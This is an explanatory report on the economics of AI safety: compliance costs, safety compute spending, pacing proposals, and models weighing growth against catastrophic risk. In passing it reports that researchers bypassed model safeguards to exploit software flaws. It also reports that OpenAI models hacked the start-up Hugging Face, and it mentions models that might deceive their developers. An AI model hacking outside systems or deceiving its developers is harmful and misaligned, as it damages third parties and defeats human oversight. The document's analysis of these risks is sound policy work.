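The American state laws are harder to study. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws start in 2027, and all three apply to only a few very large companies. One big funding round could outweigh any effect of the laws on investment. Release dates, staffing and testing time would be more informative than investment figures if developers published them.

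### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

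Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the process, saying the directive hadn't specified the security concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). On 26 June the government exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's own staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after its own talks with the government.

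The reports describe uncertainty in the industry and criticism of the government, but don't measure any loss of output. If losing the models for 19 days had cut users' output by 6.4% during that time, as the ChatGPT block did in Italy, they would have lost roughly 0.3% of a year's output. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and few customers could have come to depend on it. They could also go back to their previous tools.

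The longer-term effect could be larger. A company that has seen a model become unavailable overnight may hesitate to build its business on the next one, or pay to keep a second supplier ready. Researchers could look for this by comparing how quickly companies adopted new American models before and after June, and by checking whether foreign customers moved to models they can run on their own computers. Such an effect would come as much from the order's unpredictability as from its purpose, so a published test with a fixed deadline might worry customers less even if it delayed a release for longer.

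### The case that safety rules slow growth

The best argument for this view is that rules stop small companies from entering the market, as the device and GDPR studies suggest, and that fewer entrants mean less competition and fewer new ideas. This argument doesn't depend on high compliance costs. Large developers already have lawyers and safety staff, so they can meet a new requirement that would stop a start-up. If AI speeds up research, less innovation now would also reduce later progress in other industries. Most of the damage would go unseen because it would consist of products that were never made.

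Even a small reduction in the growth rate would cost more than the usual estimates of what regulation costs. Cutting Britain's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points would cost nearly £130 billion over ten years, assuming a constant baseline GDP of about £3 trillion and discounting future losses at 3.5% a year. That is 19 times the £6.66 billion the British government estimated that complying with EU-style rules would cost.

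The evidence doesn't show that AI safety rules have an effect of that size. The French estimate of 0.1 points comes from duties that have applied across the whole economy for many years. To match it, rules for a few frontier developers would have to slow growth by as much through a single industry. That is possible if AI becomes the main source of growth, but the claim then depends as much on an assumption about AI's importance as on evidence about regulation.

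### Accidents and lost trust slow growth too

An industry can also lose years of growth because it wasn't careful enough. Silicone breast implants went on sale in the United States in the 1960s, before federal law required evidence that such devices were safe. After thousands of women reported illnesses, the FDA took silicone implants off the general market in 1992. Dow Corning, the main manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and eventually agreed to a settlement that Rogers puts at $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars. The FDA didn't allow silicone implants back on general sale until 2006.

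Later scientific reviews found no good evidence that the implants caused most of the serious diseases named in the lawsuits, although the implants did cause local problems such as ruptures. Studying the implants before selling them would have taken time and money, but it might have spared the industry a 14-year closure. The June withdrawal was a similar but much smaller case in AI. A reported weakness in the safeguards led to an abrupt order that shut out every customer.

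This reply supports only rules that make accidents or sudden bans less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scandal will set back the adoption of AI by two years, and a testing rule would cut that chance to 5%. The expected saving is:

0.05 × 24 months = 1.2 months

Judged only by its effect on growth, the rule is worthwhile if it delays adoption by one month but not by two. If the rule produced only paperwork and left the chance of a scandal at 10%, any delay would be a loss.

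## Working out what safety costs an AI developer in compute and time

Frontier developers do much of their safety work without a law requiring it, so estimates of compliance costs miss much of what they spend on safety. The full cost is usually called the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines it as the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that isn't. This cost can take the form of lower performance, more computing power (compute) or more time.

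Safety training can make a model worse at its job. For instance, a chatbot that has learned to refuse help with cyberattacks may also refuse to answer a security engineer's legitimate question. A developer can measure this loss by giving the model the same tests before and after the training. If it solves 80 of 100 tasks before and 78 after, the loss is two tasks.

The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data. Anthropic found the same year that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered small models' scores on many tests but raised some of the larger models' scores.

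In both cases the training taught models to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so the gain didn't come from safety alone. Jensen and colleagues expect a low or negative tax where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, but that requires customers to notice the danger. Customers can see that a chatbot is rude, but not that it would deceive its developer under unusual conditions, so these examples are weak evidence about how much compute and time it would take to prevent a catastrophe.

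### What developers have promised and spent

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two early benchmarks for safety spending. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

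OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only the compute it had secured by mid-2023. If the company's compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI broke up the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to 20%.

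The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which introduced regular measurements of its research in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of what the company counted as safety.

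Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety spending because some safety research depends more on people. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the figures as 6% to 12% of computing resources going to "safety monitoring", but they are shares of research compute and cover more than monitoring.

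Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on the S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If the July share held for the whole half-year:

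Actual safety compute: 6% × $5.93 billion = $356 million

A third, as Bengio proposed: $5.93 billion ÷ 3 = $1.98 billion

On these figures, safety took about 4% of all the company's compute. The conversion leaves out safety researchers' salaries and treats internal use as research, so the true share could be higher or lower. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's draft S-1 didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The draft called the returns on that spending unclear and acknowledged that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

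Anthropic could have used the safety compute, which cost $356 million, to serve customers instead. The company took in $16.29 billion in revenue from the $2.38 billion of compute that did serve customers, or $6.84 for every dollar. At that rate, the safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because new customers might pay less than existing ones. But Anthropic says demand exceeds its capacity, so it could have earned some of that revenue.

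### Putting a price on delay

Safety has also delayed work at Anthropic, which postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January wasn't good enough. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the start-up Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports.

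An upper estimate of the cost of six weeks can start from revenue growth. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% below where it would have been:

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) = 16%

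That is $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The actual loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic's growth also depends on getting more chips, and chips that aren't training a model can serve customers. The company can also keep selling its existing models during the delay. A developer could get a better estimate by forecasting profit with and without the delay, including earnings from the freed chips.

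### Why a model supplier may spend too little

A developer that sells access to its model doesn't receive all the benefit of making it safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this with a model of one AI supplier and several competing firms that use its product, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. They make their decisions in this order:

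1. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, in competition with one another.

The supplier pays for extra training before it knows what fees it can charge. Suppose $1 million of training would save ten agencies $150,000 each. Together, the supplier and the agencies would be $500,000 better off. But if the supplier could capture only half the savings through higher fees, it would collect $750,000 and lose $250,000, so it wouldn't do the training.

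The agencies have a different incentive, because a safer chatbot lowers their costs and helps them take customers from rivals. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, while the supplier may invest too little. A legal minimum for safety raises investment whether it applies to the supplier or the firms. A strict minimum also cuts profits, which could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

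Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors that become rarer as a developer adds training data, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety training doesn't make the product less useful. The gap in incentives is probably wider for a catastrophe, because most victims would have no contract with the supplier or the firms, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

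Competition between developers can add to the problem. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. For each developer:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it gets more capable, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

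If compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, this factor is 0.84, so the system becomes less safe despite the extra compute used for safety. When θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19 and the system becomes safer. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which means that safety can't keep up with the growth in performance.

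Subsidies have similarly mixed effects. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make the race closer and more dangerous, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues assume values for θ rather than measuring it, so we can't tell from their model whether a tax on AI chips would help today.

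### Who should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a developer should get extra compute for safety. In his starting scenario, capability research uses 50% of compute, safety research 5%, and customers 45%. The scenario covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Compute doubles every six months during this period.

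A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. It can make customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, and it can't delay any capability by more than 12 months. Gan measures services with an index of quantity and quality, not in money. The index rises with the square root of customers' compute, so their share falls by more than 11.5%:

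Customers: 45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

Safety: 5% + (45% − 35.2%) = 14.8%

Nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning about safety by only 36%, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Holding the new shares constant cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

Better timing cuts it to 51% with the same loss to customers. The developer starts by giving safety more than a third of its compute and returns to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the final capability level. Early safety research protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less early on, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

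The extra compute could come from capability research instead. Halving that research's share would delay the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also means more months of risk from the models already in use. On balance, in Gan's scenario, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. It also postpones better models, along with the compute that customers could receive once capability research ends. The comparison therefore depends on how much of that compute they could use:

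| Source of extra safety compute | Delays new capabilities | Risk reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | No | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | Yes | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | Yes | 0.111 |

Gan's funding threshold is the share of compute customers would receive after the takeoff period at which taking compute from them now breaks even with taking it from capability research. The threshold is 63.5%. If customers would receive more than that, taking compute from them now reduces risk with a smaller loss. If they would receive less, capability research should give up some compute too. The threshold rises as the regulator asks for a larger sacrifice, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more. At three times the original sacrifice, taking the additional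 compute from capability research causes a smaller loss, however much customers could use later.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because slowing it a little then causes less delay. Gan points out that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users. Tom's Hardware's lower estimate for training, research and internal use is 66%, and subtracting about 4% for safety leaves 62%, just below 64%. Both figures are minimums and some of the compute is for internal use, so capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

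### How much the result owes to its assumptions

Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%, and the same sacrifice cuts it to 14%. The two results look like separate findings, but they come from one proportional reduction. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H):

| Starting probability | Starting H | Final H | Final probability |
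|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 14% |

H falls by 49% both times, so someone who thinks the starting risk is 10% would end up with about 5%. Because the result depends on the starting risk assumed, the model provides no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgments.

The 49% reduction also depends on the model's assumption that safety research works well. Gan takes the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That example also supposes that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk by that much. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk at full speed would be 98%, and giving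 up 11.5% of services at a constant rate would lower it only to 97%.

The result also depends on how Gan values customer services. With constant shares, an 11.5% sacrifice leaves a risk of 65% if the value of services rises in direct proportion to compute, compared with 58% if it rises with the square root of compute, as he assumes. His main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and he models a single developer whose rivals don't react. The comparison between sources of compute is more useful to a policymaker than the 51% figure, but it too can reverse within the range of assumptions he tests.

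### A waiting period for new models

Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress bar developers from using a powerful new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Researchers could use the time to test the model and improve security. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan.

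The proposal wouldn't stop research for 90 days, because developers could continue with their older models. Gan doesn't analyse the proposal, but his scenario allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. He assumes better models make research ten times as fast over 18 months. If that gain came at a steady rate, researchers using models 60 to 90 days old would work 22% to 32% more slowly. In his model, that is equivalent to cutting capability research from 50% of compute to between 30% and 23%. Anthropic's 14 days would slow research by about 6%.

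A waiting period doesn't give safety researchers any more compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose moving compute directly out of capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, capability research would still run at 55% of its original speed.

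Companies would have to log what their chips are doing so that auditors could check the split. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the roughly 4% Anthropic appears to use for safety. It is also hard to tell safety research from capability research when the same experiment can serve both. Gan notes that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September sets no share of compute for safety, so it avoids the problem.

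OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss alone while its models became much more capable.

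### Too weak, too strong or too risky alone

Some of Amodei's critics want a ban. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues that slowing down isn't enough and that the law should prohibit AI too powerful for humans to control. Representative Ro Khanna had already called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). If safety research is as unproductive as in Gan's pessimistic case, a few extra months would achieve little, and these critics would have the better argument. Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

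Other critics object to giving the government such power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, wrote that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not the officials in charge of it. He also expects rules for frontier developers to favour companies that can afford large legal teams. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

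A developer that slows down alone also risks losing customers to its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will limit the pace of development only if the rest of the industry does too. The six-week delay is a partial exception, and Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

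He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Using compute that now serves customers for safety work would preserve the lead, since in Gan's model this doesn't delay capabilities, but Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve.

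## Deciding how much growth to give up for lower risk

To decide whether a safer economy is worth some lost growth, economists need to measure both in the same unit. They usually use money, and convert the risk of death into money using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

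### What a 1% risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so $100,000 is more than a year's income. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 6% of income. The calculation counts only people alive now. The figure is also for removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much.

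Jones compares the risk from AI with the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, about $3,400 each, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk entirely would have been worth $30,000 per person. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The pandemic shows that people will accept a large loss of income when they are afraid of dying, but Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI, whereas people knew during the pandemic that staying at home reduced infections.

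The same arithmetic gives a switching value for a smaller sacrifice. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person:

$8,500 ÷ $10 million = 0.085%

The money is well spent if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. The same test applies to a delay. If AI would raise GDP by 10% in equal steps over ten years, delaying every step by a year would cost about 1% of GDP in each of those years. To be worthwhile, the delay would also need to lower the risk by about 0.085 percentage points.

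### Jones's model of safety spending

To find the best amount to spend, Jones needs to know how much risk each dollar removes. In his baseline there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and each year's worth of GDP halves what is still removable:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years' worth of GDP spent)

The model weighs this reduction against the pleasure people lose by consuming less. It recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP over the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

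| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Five years until the danger | 16.9% | 0.78% |
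| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including risks of up to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

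These results are too high for the value of life that the model starts from, which is $10 million. In the baseline, people give up about $134,000 each over ten years to lower their risk of dying by 0.33 percentage points. Someone who valued their life at $10 million would refuse that trade, because the reduction would be worth only $33,000 to them.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so it gives lives ten times too much weight relative to income. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 1% risk then gives the result Jones reports for 0.1%, which is zero spending. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Most of the random runs would also give zero spending.

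Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still use the corrected model to argue for spending a large share of GDP on reducing the risk. But the model doesn't support Jones's claim that even a risk of 1%, which he chose to be conservative, justifies such spending. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending anything is optimal in the corrected model only when the risk is above about 2.4%.

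### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, society has to decide how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up".

Running the AI for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. At ten times, the expected loss from a 1% risk equals the 10% gain in consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption improves their lives less. Society should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten.

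How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years:

chance of extinction = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%

When γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after only four and a half years, by which time consumption is 57% higher and society has accepted a 4% risk. When γ is 3, society stops after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, even when γ is 1.

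In a second model, people face the whole risk at once. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, including for an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight and for one that also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
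| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption is worth little risk when γ is 2, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. In Jones's units, well-being is:

7 − 1 ÷ consumption

Consumption is 1 today, so well-being is 6, and it can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap even without AI.

Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't shrink in this way. The years of life that medicine adds can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cared only about the total number of years lived would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

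Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the risk that is acceptable if AI extends lives and the risk that is acceptable if it doesn't. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. Caring about future generations therefore doesn't necessarily make someone more cautious in this model.

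These limits apply to a choice between AI now and AI never, and a delay gives up much less. If AI would cut the annual death rate by half a percentage point, a five-year delay would mean extra deaths equal to about 2.5% of the population. Leaving aside lost consumption, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, but his model doesn't include that option. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view many people would reject.

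People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Those with low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so in the model they should be willing to accept more risk. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs building AI, whose choices would expose everyone else to the risk, may tolerate more of it than the average person.

### The thresholds in *The Economics of p(doom)*

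"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world in which AI takes over the main decisions and the economy grows by 30% a year with one in which people stay in charge and it grows by 1.75%. With γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find that society should develop such AI only under these conditions:

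- If the danger comes all at once, the risk must be below 0.28%.
- If AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, this must happen at least 196 years after it takes over.
- If there is a 0.003% risk at the start, the chance of a disaster 50 years later must be below about 1.2%.

If the yearly danger keeps rising as people get richer, they find that society should never develop it.

The 0.28% threshold is far lower than Jones's figures, mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. People that far above the minimum gain almost nothing from growth, so a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's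 model.

With a more realistic minimum, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16%. This assumes that people consume 16 times the minimum, so that an American would need about $3,000 a year to survive and a year of life would be worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to policy, even for someone who agrees with the rest of the model.

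Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society should pay to remove the risk. With γ at 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The economy in this case grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much would put people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The figure is a poor guide to what a country growing by 2% a year could afford.

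### Can faster growth make people safer?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that giving up growth does not always lower risk in the long run. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when people have technology that could destroy them but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth raises the risk at first but shortens the dangerous period.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state risk, which depends on the technology people already have, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 40 years, causes a 0.2% risk each year for a century, and then becomes safe. The total risk is 18%. If all technology develops twice as fast, the danger arrives in 20 years and lasts for 50, so the total falls to 10%. Stopping development halfway through the dangerous period would be the worst choice, because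 the yearly risk would never end.

Not everyone gains from the faster path, because the risk over the next 40 years rises from zero to about 4%. Someone who counts only people alive now, as Jones does in his spending model, could reasonably oppose an acceleration that someone concerned with the distant future would support.

Wealth gives a second reason to expect safety later. Richer people lose less well-being when they give up some consumption, and they have more to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that danger rises with technology and falls when society gives up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. For instance, danger might double when technology doubles, and fall to a quarter when society halves the share of possible consumption it uses. If technology became four times as productive and people used 40% of what they could consume:

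Consumption: 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times today's level

Danger: 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 times today's level

They would be 60% richer and face 36% less danger. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, as some kinds of pollution have.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if doing many at once makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk. A newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), weighs this against the danger from existing technology. Some growth is still safer than none, though there may be a speed above which more growth adds to the risk. In the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate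 "may easily be high".

This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their first result applies only when every technology relevant to the risk speeds up together. If AI capabilities improve twice as fast while the methods for controlling AI improve at the same rate as before, the risk can go up. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original paper, a commenter raises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. Yudkowsky thinks the work of building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making AI safe, so extra resources would help the unsafe projects more.

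A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* notes that if risk is low today and will become very high before it falls again, staying at today's level of development might be safer. Society could also spend a larger share of its income on safety without changing its growth rate. Both sides could support that, which would avoid most of the dispute.

### Adopting slowly or learning quickly

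Society can decide how quickly to adopt new technology even if the speed of invention doesn't change. According to Jones's summary of their work, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman concluded in 2024 that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology slowly when its harms would be hard to reverse. Waiting gives people time to find out how dangerous it is. In 2025, the economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion for cases where people discover a technology's harms only by using it. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards.

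A simple example shows why they differ. Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion a year if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would do $20 billion of damage a year. If a year's use would reveal the fault and switching the technology off would end the damage, the expected gain from the first year is:

0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion

Waiting would lose that gain and provide no new information. But suppose the damage would continue for 50 years after the switch-off, and two years of laboratory research could find the fault in advance. Waiting would then give up $16 billion in benefits to avoid an expected loss of $200 billion.

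The lending model in the earlier examples is closer to Gans's case because a bank can turn it off, correct its decisions and compensate borrowers. Extinction is the extreme version of Acemoglu and Lensman's case, since nobody would survive to apply any lessons from it. A government could therefore encourage fast adoption of ordinary AI products while requiring long tests for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

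Regulators may not know which case they are in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), discussed in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), find that the best protection against being wrong is a speed limit that changes as people learn more about the danger.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help someone engineer a pandemic. He finds that faster science is clearly worthwhile if he leaves aside the possibility that civilisation ends. Once he includes it, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses and how much he values the distant future. He also suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, spending several years developing protective technologies first could be very valuable. This would change the order in which technologies arrive, and needn't slow growth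 much.

### What nobody has measured

All of these models need a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate from past cases, and disagreement about that probability affects the result more than any of the economics does. Growiec and Prettner collect published estimates that range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky). At the 0.38% given by a group of skilled forecasters, optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model is zero. At the AI researchers' median of 5% or 10%, it is 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP.

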